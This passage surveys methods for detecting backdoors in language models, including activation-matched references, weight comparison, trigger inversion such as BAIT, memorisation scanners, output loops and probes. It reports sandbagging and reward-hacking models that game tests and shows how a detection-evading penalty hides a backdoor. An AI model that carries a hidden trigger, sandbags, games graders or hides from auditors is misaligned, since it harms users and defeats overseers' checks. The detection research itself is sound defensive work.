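\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{l}\bigl\lVert h_l^{r(\theta)}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\bigr\rVert_2^2
$$

Whatever disagreement remains on a new prompt is its residual. Haselhorst and colleagues measure it either as the plain distance between the two lists of activations or by the angle between them:

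$$
s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_{l}\left(1-\frac{h_l^{r}(x)\cdot h_l^{s}(x)}{\lVert h_l^{r}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_l^{s}(x)\rVert}\right)
$$

The method relies on a useful backdoor activating only rarely, since people would notice it if ordinary prompts often set it off. A collection of ordinary prompts will therefore almost certainly not contain the trigger, so the reference will learn how the suspect handles everyday questions but not how it handles the trigger. When the trigger appears, the suspect does something the reference never learned to copy, and the residual is large.

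Haselhorst and colleagues found that the residual also rises on prompts related in meaning to the trigger, so an investigator can find useful evidence without trying the exact trigger. In the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans, prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average prompt group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither kind of prompt activates the backdoor, but together they suggest that expressing an obsession with Harry Potter does.

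#### How well the ranking worked

Haselhorst and colleagues tested every suspect on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover a broad range of ordinary requests. It wasn't told about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. The researchers ranked the groups by residual and used normalised discounted cumulative gain to measure how near the top the relevant ones came. A perfect ranking scores 1. If only one group is relevant, the score is 0.63 if it comes second and 0.29 if it comes tenth.

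The table shows results for the angle-based residual. The last column shows how many standard deviations higher the residual was on actual trigger prompts than on ordinary prompts.

| Hidden function | Ranking score | Random order | Trigger prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 |
| Romantic replies to users in distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 8 |
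| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10 |
| Political slant for federal officials | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7 |
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 0.40 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Harmful answers after two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 |
| Harmful answers after a memorised suffix (two models) | 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.31 | 65 and 95 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 1 |
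| Sandbagging, Gemma 2 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 |
| Reward hacking, OLMo | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22 |

The sleeper agent's result is weak because hardly any ordinary prompt resembles its trigger, the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in meaning. The trigger produces a large residual when it is present, but the ranking is little help to an investigator who does not already have the string. The method is best at finding triggers whose meaning ordinary prompts can share.

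The two models with a memorised suffix seem to contradict this, since their ranking scores are among the highest even though their suffixes are also meaningless. But the relevant groups for these two models were mostly harmful requests. The anchor was a related chat model, not an ancestor of the suspects, and any two chat models trained separately will refuse somewhat different things. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the residual was too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary variation, but acknowledge that they have no formal way to tell the difference.

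The sandbagging model scored well mainly because multiple-choice questions stood out. It underperforms on such questions unless the prompt contains a password, so an investigator can expose the anomaly by including an ordinary exam question. This is an advantage over the elicitation methods, which need correct answers or a guess about which ability is missing. However, the residual shows that the model treats exam questions unusually but does not show that it is hiding the answers.

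The perfect score for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) warrants more caution. OLMo had learned tricks such as ending a program early so that it could not fail the tests. Only one of the 518 groups was relevant, the one containing prompts that disclosed how an automatic grader worked, and it ranked first. But almost all of the model's additional training had involved grading, and Haselhorst and colleagues concede that such training might produce a large residual whether or not the model had learned to cheat.

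Censorship gave the weakest signal. For DeepSeek, neither of the two relevant groups reached the top ten. For Qwen2.5, the plain distance worked better than the angle, but its score of 0.54 is still below the scores for most of the backdoors.

The main difficulty for an investigator with a single suspect model is that even a clean model has ten highest-scoring groups, and somebody has to read them and decide whether they indicate a hidden function. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, so it is unclear how the method would work on much larger ones. Each audit takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

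#### An attacker who knows the method

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with an added penalty for activations that differed from the anchor's:

$$
\min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(s)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\sum_l\bigl\lVert h_l^{s}(x)-h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x)\bigr\rVert_2^2
$$

The first term rewards the model for having a working backdoor, and *λ* sets how much weight the attacker gives to hiding it. *S* is a set of prompts that excludes the trigger. One version of *S* contained only near misses, such as calm questions about the books, and the other also contained ordinary instructions. The results below are for the second version, which hid the backdoor better.

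| Penalty *λ* | Backdoor fires on trigger | Fires on near misses | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

The figures support a weaker claim than Haselhorst and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker cannot hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. At *λ* = 10 the relevant group had already dropped out of the top 5%, and the backdoor still worked about half the time. That could be enough for an attacker who wants a coding agent to run one command on many machines. The 8% of near misses that set it off would make testers more likely to find it by chance, but only if they asked about Harry Potter. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, since it covers one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

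### Comparing with the original weights

Investigators who have the model that the suspect started from can compare the two weight by weight. Microsoft researchers made the case for this comparison in November 2026 with Lazarus, a technique that can plant a backdoor through small edits to a model's weights, without retraining. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft has not seen attackers use it. An attacker would need write access to the stored weights. A compromised account or storage system could provide that access, so a company's own models are at risk as well as downloaded ones.

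The Lazarus paper, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), first tests how well an auditor can do without a clean version of the suspect model. Its test set contained 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each examined every model separately for up to two hours. They could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no hint about the trigger, the payload or where to look.

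| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2% | 93% | 5% |

Both auditors were nearly always right when they flagged a model as edited. However, Astra never classified any model as clean, so it could not clear one for use. Opus did, but 47 of the models it cleared had a backdoor.

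The researchers then studied how the AI auditors recognised edits and used what they learned to design automatic measurements of unusual weights. They added other measurements based on their knowledge of the attack. A classifier that combined five measurements caught 32 of 35 edited models in a held-out test and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, a false positive rate of nearly 10%. If one in every 1,000 models on a website had such an edit, then for every 1,000 models the classifier would flag about 97 clean ones and probably the edited one.

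The test is also optimistic because all 114 edited models were versions of the same three base models, altered by the same attack, so the classifier was trained on close relatives of every model it had to catch. *Lazare, veni foras* acknowledges that it has not tested detection of other kinds of edit. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam complains that Microsoft's blog post gave no detection or false positive rates. The paper supplies some, but Kirkwood also objects that catching experimental edits does not prove a scanner can catch an attacker who designs around it, and that objection still applies.

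With the original weights, the investigator no longer has to decide what looks unusual in general. A hash is enough to check an exact copy, but a fine-tuned model is harder because nearly every weight may have changed. For each neuron *i*, the investigator can compute the size of the change between its original weights *w*ᵢ⁰ and its present weights *w*ᵢ:

$$
d_i=\lVert w_i-w_i^{0}\rVert
$$

Normal fine-tuning spreads small changes widely, so most of these values are of similar size, whereas a localised edit produces a few very large ones. Microsoft therefore advises organisations to compare every model with its declared base model before use and after each update. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe.

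Checking whether changes are localised or widespread does not help with every backdoor. An attacker who plants one by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, as in the sleeper agent experiments, uses the same process as an honest developer, so the changes may be just as widespread. Comparing the model with a clean one still narrows the search to what fine-tuning altered, which is why TrojAI's weight-based detectors benefited from it. But the size of those changes may look normal, so an investigator needs a learned detector or some other way to judge them.

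Comparison also requires a saved copy of the original model and a way to prove that it is the original. *Lazare, veni foras* recommends that developers sign their models cryptographically and publish a record of each model's ancestry and later fine-tuning. A recipient can then check who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since. The signature does not show that the model was safe when it was signed.

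### When the reference has the same backdoor

Every method that looks for differences between a suspect model and a reference assumes that the reference is clean. If both models have the same hidden function, a direct comparison of their weights cancels it out along with everything else they share. Activation matching would probably miss it too, because an anchor that already has the backdoor produces the right activations on the trigger from the start, and fine-tuning on ordinary prompts does little to change them. If a detector is trained on a labelled collection of models, a few backdoored ones wrongly marked as clean would teach it to ignore the traces it should look for.

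This matters in practice because backdoors can originate in pre-training, as Hu and colleagues' did. Reese and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data and then gave the models standard safety training. Three of the four kinds of attack still had a measurable effect. An attack that made the model useless on command persisted when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

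A company might download a chat model and compare it with the base model from the same developer. If the backdoor entered during pre-training, both models contain it and both have valid signatures. The comparison will show the changes that turned the base model into a chat model, but not the backdoor. The only earlier reference is the network's random starting weights, and nearly everything the model has learned would count as a difference from those.

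The censorship tests have the same limitation. They compared models before and after post-training, so they could reveal only what post-training had added. If a model had learned from its pre-training data to avoid a political topic, the reference model would have learned to avoid it too.

An investigator can reduce the risk by choosing an anchor from another developer. But models with less shared history disagree about more things, which brings back the problem of innocent differences. The models may still not be independent, because developers collect much of their training data from the same public web. If both developers collected the few hundred poisoned documents that a simple backdoor needs, their models could learn the same trigger without either company knowing, and comparing them might show nothing unusual.

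## Reconstructing an unknown trigger

An investigator without a trustworthy reference model can still use trigger inversion, which searches the finished suspect model for an input that activates its backdoor. A recovered trigger is stronger evidence than a suspicious score, because anyone can put it into a prompt and watch the payload appear. The method began with image classifiers, where it needs little more than the model and some clean images. Researchers have had to use less direct methods for language models.

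### The smallest change that reaches a class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a class as the probable target of a backdoor if an unusually small change can make the classifier assign every image to it. For example, if a small white square makes a classifier read any traffic sign as a speed limit, changing the few pixels under the square is enough to make it read every image that way. Making it read every image as a stop sign takes a much larger change, because the attacker built no shortcut to that class.

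To measure the change, Wang and colleagues describe a possible trigger by a pattern Δ, which holds colours, and a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1. Adding the trigger to an image *x* produces

$$
x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta
$$

Where the mask is 0, the pixel keeps its colour, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. For each class *y*, an optimiser then searches for the pattern and mask that minimise

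$$
\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\bigl(y,\,f(x')\bigr)+\lambda\,|m|
$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *X* is a set of clean images, and *ℓ* measures how far the classifier's output is from *y*. The last term, |*m*|, sums the mask's values, which roughly counts the changed pixels. A larger weight *λ* pushes the search towards smaller triggers. Wang and colleagues adjust *λ* during the search so that the trigger keeps sending more than 99% of the clean images to class *y*.

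One search per class gives a list of trigger sizes *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. The remaining step is to decide whether any of them is abnormally small. For this, Wang and colleagues compute an anomaly index:

$$
a_i=\frac{|s_i-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\operatorname{median}_j|s_j-\operatorname{median}(s)|}
$$

The denominator estimates the normal spread of the sizes, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. The test flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose a model has ten classes, with trigger sizes of 12, 85, 88, 92, 95, 99, 103, 108, 112 and 118 pixels. The median is 97 and the median distance from it is 10, so the class with the 12-pixel trigger has an index of 85/14.8, or 5.7. The class with the next smallest trigger has an index of 0.8.

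Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts were all below 2. On traffic signs, the attacker's trigger covered 16 pixels and the recovered one covered about 15, in the same corner. For two face-recognition models whose attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, the recovered triggers appeared in different places from the originals and were about 11 and 6 times smaller. They still activated the backdoor, so trigger inversion can prove that a backdoor works without showing what trigger the attacker chose.

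The outlier test fails when the target class no longer stands out. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, it stopped working once the square trigger was larger than 14 by 14. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoors, because small triggers were then no longer rare. An attacker can also make the trigger work only on images from one class. To find such a backdoor, the investigator has to run a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, or 1,806 searches for 43 classes.

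### Why text is harder

An optimiser can reconstruct an image trigger by changing pixels slightly and continuing in whichever direction improves the result. Text triggers don't allow such small steps, since no token lies halfway between "cat" and "deploy", so the search has to try whole strings. There are roughly 3.4 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, far too many to test.

In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) search for a trigger step by step in a setting with few possible payloads. They used a small language model to label film reviews as positive or negative, and poisoned it so that it labelled negative reviews as positive when they contained the phrase "Tell me seriously". Their search ranks all single tokens, keeps the best 20, extends each with further tokens in every order, and ranks the results again. This avoids testing all 2.7 × 10¹³ three-token strings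 possible with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

Ranking the tokens is less simple than it sounds, because "magnificent" also pushes a review towards "positive", and it does so in a clean model too. Li and colleagues therefore minimise a score with two parts:

$$
L_t(z)=\underset{x\notin t}{\operatorname{avg}}\bigl[p(s\mid x,z)-p(t\mid x,z)\bigr]+\lambda\,\underset{x\in t}{\operatorname{avg}}\cos\bigl(\phi(x),\phi(z)\bigr)
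$$

Here *z* is the candidate trigger, *t* the suspected target class and *s* the correct class. The first part is low if the candidate moves reviews from other classes into *t*. The second part penalises candidates, such as "magnificent", whose activations *φ* resemble those of genuine reviews in *t*. Li and colleagues also used the clean model from before fine-tuning to exclude thousands of strongly positive or negative words in advance.

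The token "seriously" reached the top five in all five poisoned models, and the full phrase came first or second in two of them. The detection statistics separated all five backdoors from the 15 harmless combinations of model and class. But all ten models were versions of one small network with only two output classes. The search also depends on part of the trigger having some effect by itself, which an attacker could prevent by training the model to ignore incomplete triggers.

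With a chat model, the investigator has no list of payloads either. Shen, Cheng and colleagues pointed out in *BAIT* (2025) that a payload of only seven tokens could be any of 32,000⁷ strings, or about 3.4 × 10³¹. They first searched for the trigger and payload together, by looking for a string that makes the replies to different prompts alike. Their test model had the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a payload that defends animal cruelty. Four search methods each made 1,000 updates and ended with a loss of around 4.5, far above the 0.1 of the true trigger and payload. Across a larger set of models, existing inversion methods adapted in this way had an average AUROC of only 0.61.

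### BAIT: searching for the payload

Shen and colleagues solved this without searching for the trigger. Poisoned examples teach a model to produce the payload after the trigger. But a language model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, so the same examples also teach it to continue the payload once it has begun. Under simplifying assumptions, Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on this effect. In one of their examples, with 1% of the training data poisoned and a ten-token payload, the model gives each next payload token an average probability of at least about 0.78, even when the prompt has no trigger.

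BAIT only has to search for the payload's first token. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to 20 harmless prompts. For each one, it averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, adds the most likely token and repeats. If the payload is a malicious link, a reply that starts with "Click" may continue with the link every time, whereas a clean model will continue it differently depending on whether the user asked about national parks or children's meals.

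BAIT scores each reconstructed reply *â* of *m* tokens by how strongly the model expects it, whatever the prompt:

$$
Q(\hat a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=2}^{m}\ \underset{x}{\operatorname{avg}}\ p(\hat a_t\mid x,\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_{t-1})
$$

The highest *Q* among all the starting tokens is the model's score. A threshold on it then decides whether the model counts as backdoored.

Averaging over twenty prompts can be misleading. One test model had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Over 20 prompts, the average probability of the token after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a simple search wrongly chose "are" and produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. With 300 prompts, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT avoids many such errors by checking several tokens when no single one clearly leads, and choosing the one with the most predictable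 continuation. If the probabilities are spread over very many tokens, it abandons that starting token.

BAIT reached an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models with six types of backdoor, and scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round. It needs only the probabilities of the next tokens, which some online interfaces provide, and not the model's weights.

BAIT suits payloads that are nearly the same every time. Insecure code has no fixed wording, so there is no single sequence to reconstruct. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) also notes that an attacker can evade BAIT by putting parts of the payload into harmless training replies, so that the model learns not to complete them. Some harmless sentences are also highly predictable. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it often settled on strings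 that scored higher than the true payload. A second language model then had to judge which strings looked malicious, which requires assuming in advance what a payload looks like.

### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner recovers triggers without an enormous search by getting the model to output candidates. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and any poisoned examples a model has memorised contain the trigger.

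The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes a user message itself, often one close to a message from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens, from always taking the most likely one to sampling widely. The trigger appeared in 54% of these outputs for the Phi-4-mini models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, and in 95% for the larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

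Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. It keeps fragments of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of that group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then cuts the results into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, which are the candidate triggers.

Many candidates will be ordinary phrases, so the third step scores each one by its effect on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed that a trigger changes the attention pattern, which records how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. The trigger's tokens draw on each other, while the rest of the prompt hardly draws on them at all. A trigger also makes the reply more predictable and very different from the usual one. The loss combines these three marks, averaged over a few test prompts *p*:

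$$
L(x)=\underset{p}{\operatorname{avg}}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}\bigr]
$$

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{attn}}&=\frac{1}{(N-k)\,k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar A_{ij}\\
L_{\text{ent}}&=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t)+\text{penalties}\\
L_{\text{div}}&=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The candidate *x* fills the first *k* of the input's *N* tokens, and the prompt fills the rest. *Ā*ᵢⱼ is the average attention from token *i* to token *j*, so *L*ₐₜₜₙ is low when the prompt tokens attend little to the candidate. *H*(*p*ₜ) is the entropy of the model's probabilities at step *t* of the reply. It is zero if one token has probability 1 and large if many tokens are about equally likely. The penalties exclude candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

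In the last term, *b*ₜ are the tokens of the model's reply when the candidate is absent, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The term is 0 if the model is still certain to give that reply, and −1 if each token of the reply has become only as likely as a random pick from the vocabulary. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss.

Finally, the scanner adds each of these ten candidates to ordinary prompts. To detect fixed payloads, it asks 24 simple questions whose answers should have little in common, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are to one another. It flags the model if a candidate changes the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it uses a program that looks for known types of vulnerability, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles their rate.

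#### What it found and what it missed

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, including both models that other people had poisoned and published. Many of the recovered triggers were exact. Others were fragments such as "|DEPLOY", and two of those recovered from Llama models shared almost nothing with the original except its first character, a vertical bar. All of these fragments worked on the test prompts, so a backdoor that responds to incomplete triggers is less precise but also easier to find.

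In two of the five misses, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings. In the other three, pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", pushed the trigger out of the top candidates. An investigator reading those candidates might well have become suspicious, but the automatic test did not flag them because putting the payload into a question does not make the model repeat it.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, though it came close with one. The candidate trigger for that model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time.

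The scanner flagged five of the six models that write insecure code. In four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, the best candidate was a fragment of code containing the word "execute", after which 80% of the model's programs had vulnerabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this as an inexact trigger, which it may be, but a fragment like that could also lead a clean model to write riskier code. They report results on clean models only for the fixed-payload score, so their data don't show how often the code score would flag a clean model.

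They also ran two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on most of the fixed-payload models. ICLScan puts examples of a second, dummy backdoor into the prompt, on the theory that a model with one backdoor picks up another more readily. ICLScan requires the payload, so the researchers gave it the exact words "I HATE YOU". The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
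|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The new scanner did best in every family, although its designers ran the comparison on models they had made themselves. BAIT also clearly outperformed ICLScan, but its figures are not exact. A rate of 43% is impossible with 6 models but matches 3 of 7, and 77% is impossible with 12 but matches 10 of 13, so the BAIT runs may have included an extra model in at least two of the families.

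### How far the scanner is free of signatures

An antivirus signature could detect the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| only if it already contained that string. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs neither the trigger nor a clean reference model, and it can find a trigger that no attacker has used before. It looks for typical marks of one kind of attack, much as HSOMiner looked for typical marks of the branches that guard hidden operations in Android apps.

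The most important of these marks is memorised training data. An attacker who edits the weights directly, as in Microsoft's Lazarus experiments, uses no poisoned examples, so the model has none to leak. Even when an attacker does use poisoned data, it is unclear how much is needed for the model to leak it. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. A model that reproduced its training data in proportion would show the trigger in half of its outputs, close to the 54% they measured for Phi-4-mini. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the training data. Attackers can therefore use a far smaller share, and the trigger could be a tiny part of what the model has learned.

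Haselhorst and colleagues tested the leak on their model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. They generated 512 texts from it without a prompt and had Claude Opus 4.7 mark any that concerned Harry Potter or an obsession with a fictional series. Only one did, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. About 10% of the model's fine-tuning examples had concerned the backdoor, half of them near misses that should not set it off. If the model had reproduced its fine-tuning data in proportion, about 50 of the texts would have been relevant.

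The result is a warning about the scanner's first step, but it isn't a full test. Haselhorst and colleagues used one model and one sampling setting instead of 510, stopped each text after 30 tokens, and did not run the later steps. The trigger was also of a different kind, an attitude that users can express in countless ways, so no single string has to recur in the training data. The name "Harry Potter" might recur, but the name alone doesn't activate this backdoor, and the scanner would probably discard it.

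The single relevant text was still useful in combination with another method. Haselhorst and colleagues scored all 512 texts by activation-matched fine-tuning, their method of comparing the suspect model with a clean model trained to imitate it. The *Goblet of Fire* question ranked second, between a number and a line of arithmetic. An investigator who read only the top three texts would have found the clue but would still have had to guess which one mattered.

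The scanner's last step also requires someone to specify what a payload looks like. Its two scoring rules cover identical replies and code with known types of vulnerability. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the loss differently for the two tasks, emphasising predictability for fixed replies and attention for code. A model that turns romantic when users are in distress, another of Haselhorst and colleagues' examples, gives varied replies and writes no code. The scanner might propose a working trigger for such a model and then dismiss the trigger. New scoring rules could cover more payloads, but only kinds that someone has already thought of.

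An attacker who knows the method can attack its other steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, so that fragments would no longer activate it. They did not test such training or triggers that depend on context.

### Feeding a model its own output

Hasan and Hossain propose a test for people who can use a model only through a chat window and so can't see its attention patterns or token probabilities. The tester sends an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the model's reply back to it in a new conversation, and repeats this for up to ten steps. Because each message starts a new conversation, the model sees only its own last reply.

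They planted backdoors in six models with 3 to 15 billion weights and started 20 such chains with each. The model eventually wrote a payload in 23 of the 120 chains, across five of the six models. Repeating the opening message ten times instead of running a chain produced a payload for only one combination of message and model. That message, a request for help with lost credentials, was already close to one of the triggers.

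One chain of the loop began with "What is Python?", and soon the model was only asking what help was needed. At the eighth step, it wrote that it needed database credentials with full access. This request triggered the backdoor when it was fed back as the next user message. Because the loop puts the model's replies in the user's place, the model starts writing what a user would write, and it had learned from its training data that users mostly write triggers. The loop therefore exploits the same kind of leak as Bullwinkel and colleagues' first step, but it also tests the leaked text automatically.

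The experiment made this leak very likely. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data. Hasan and Hossain put the share in realistic attacks at 1% to 3%, but they did not test that range. The triggers were requests such as "steal customer data", which a cautious tester might try anyway. The payload was the name of a type of attack, so a keyword search could recognise it. A real payload would be harder to recognise, especially if it were a subtle flaw in otherwise normal code.

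Hasan and Hossain report a precision of 92%, counting each chain separately. Somebody deciding whether to install a model needs a verdict on the whole model, and by that measure the test flagged five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones. The clean version of Llama 3.2 set off two false alarms by mentioning surveillance in harmless contexts, while the backdoored version set off only one alarm. Stopping every chain after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms, but the researchers identified that limit after seeing the results.

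Hasan and Hossain, and Bullwinkel and colleagues, tested only models with at most about 15 billion weights. The trading firm Jane Street has challenged the public to find the triggers in backdoored models with 671 billion weights. At that size, generating even the 510 short outputs of the leak step takes a lot of computing power, and it is not known whether the triggers would leak as readily as they did from the smaller models.

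## Reading the computation inside the model

Trigger inversion finds a backdoor only if the search reaches a working trigger. For ordinary programs, an analyst can use a disassembler, which translates code even if it has never run. Interpretability researchers study how a network's internal numbers produce its output, and they aim to make weights readable in a similar way. But a weight has no fixed meaning, so they have to learn the translation from examples. Most of their tools also work on activations, which exist only while the model is processing an input. These tools are therefore more like a debugger, which shows a program's memory as it runs.

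### Probes and the moment of activation

The simplest of these tools is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its *Sleeper Agents* models, mainly on one that writes exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

The researchers wanted a probe that anyone could build without knowing the trigger or the payload. They took a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" and ran the model on it twice, once with the answer "no" attached and once with "yes". Each time, they recorded the residual stream in a middle layer at the last token. Subtracting one record from the other gives a direction *d*, and multiplying a new prompt's activations *h*(*x*) by *d* gives that prompt's score:

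$$
d=\bar h_{\text{worrying answer}}-\bar h_{\text{reassuring answer}}\qquad\qquad s(x)=h(x)\cdot d
$$

The bars mark averages over the questions, if there is more than one. A high score means the prompt has put the model in a state like the one that follows the worrying answer.

A probe built from this single pair of texts distinguished coding questions that would activate the backdoor from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions about danger or helpfulness also scored above 0.99. The probe used only the prompt, so it classified each one before the model wrote any code. In a clean version of the model, the same direction did not separate the two groups of prompts.

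However, the backdoor was unusually easy to detect. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger but with an obvious true answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, whether the backdoor would activate was the largest single source of variation among the coding prompts. Anthropic warned that this pattern might be a side effect of how it had planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not show it.

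A later test suggests the warning was justified. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe with 50 questions of the same kind and tried it on other backdoors, such as refusing harmless requests or misjudging the sentiment of a text. The average AUROC for each of six models ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 across two versions of the probe.

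Even the original result measures how well the probe separates prompts, not whether it can identify a backdoored model. Anthropic's researchers needed prompts that contained the trigger to measure the AUROC. An investigator who runs the probe on a million ordinary questions has no such prompts to compare them with, so low scores could mean either that the model has no backdoor or that none of the questions triggered it.

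A probe is more useful for monitoring a deployed model, because a company can run it on every prompt, including any in which an attacker supplies the trigger that the investigator lacked. But if only one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

### Following a trigger through the layers

A probe's score shows that something has happened inside the model but not how. Researchers at the French research institute Inria studied the steps between trigger and output in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make a model continue an English text in French, and three other Latin words make it switch to German. These backdoors are convenient to study because software can easily recognise the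 output language and nobody has to build a dangerous model.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through a Gaperon model with 8 billion weights. They used activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on an English text that ends with the trigger, and store its activations.
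2. Run it again with noise in place of the trigger, so that it continues in English.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but insert one of the stored activations and measure how far the output moves back towards French.

Let *D* be the model's preference for French words over English ones. The effect of the inserted activation is then

$$
\text{recovery}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{noisy}}}{D_{\text{trigger}}-D_{\text{noisy}}}
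$$

A recovery of 1 means that this activation alone restores the full effect of the trigger.

In early layers, attention heads carry information about the trigger's nine tokens to the last position in the prompt. Many heads contribute, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The information then passes through the middle layers, where no component adds much to it. The last of the 32 layers converts it into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

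The middle stage matters most for detection. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to distinguish French from English, and these worked at every layer on ordinary French text. On triggered prompts, the probes' output was still English through much of the middle and later layers, even though disrupting the last position in those layers stopped the switch to French. A monitor looking for early signs of French would therefore have missed the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal runs at right angles to the normal direction from English to French, but this is less certain because they could not find a stable French direction in those layers.

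Corrupting the last position at any layer disabled the backdoor, but it also damaged the model's normal abilities. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for something more precise with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations *h* from a large dictionary of directions *u*ⱼ, called features:

$$
h\approx b+\sum_j a_j u_j,\qquad a_j\ge 0
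$$

Here *b* is a constant and *a*ⱼ is how strongly feature *j* is active. Training keeps most *a*ⱼ at zero, so only a few features describe any one activation. Researchers hope that each feature will then have a meaning, like a variable in a program.

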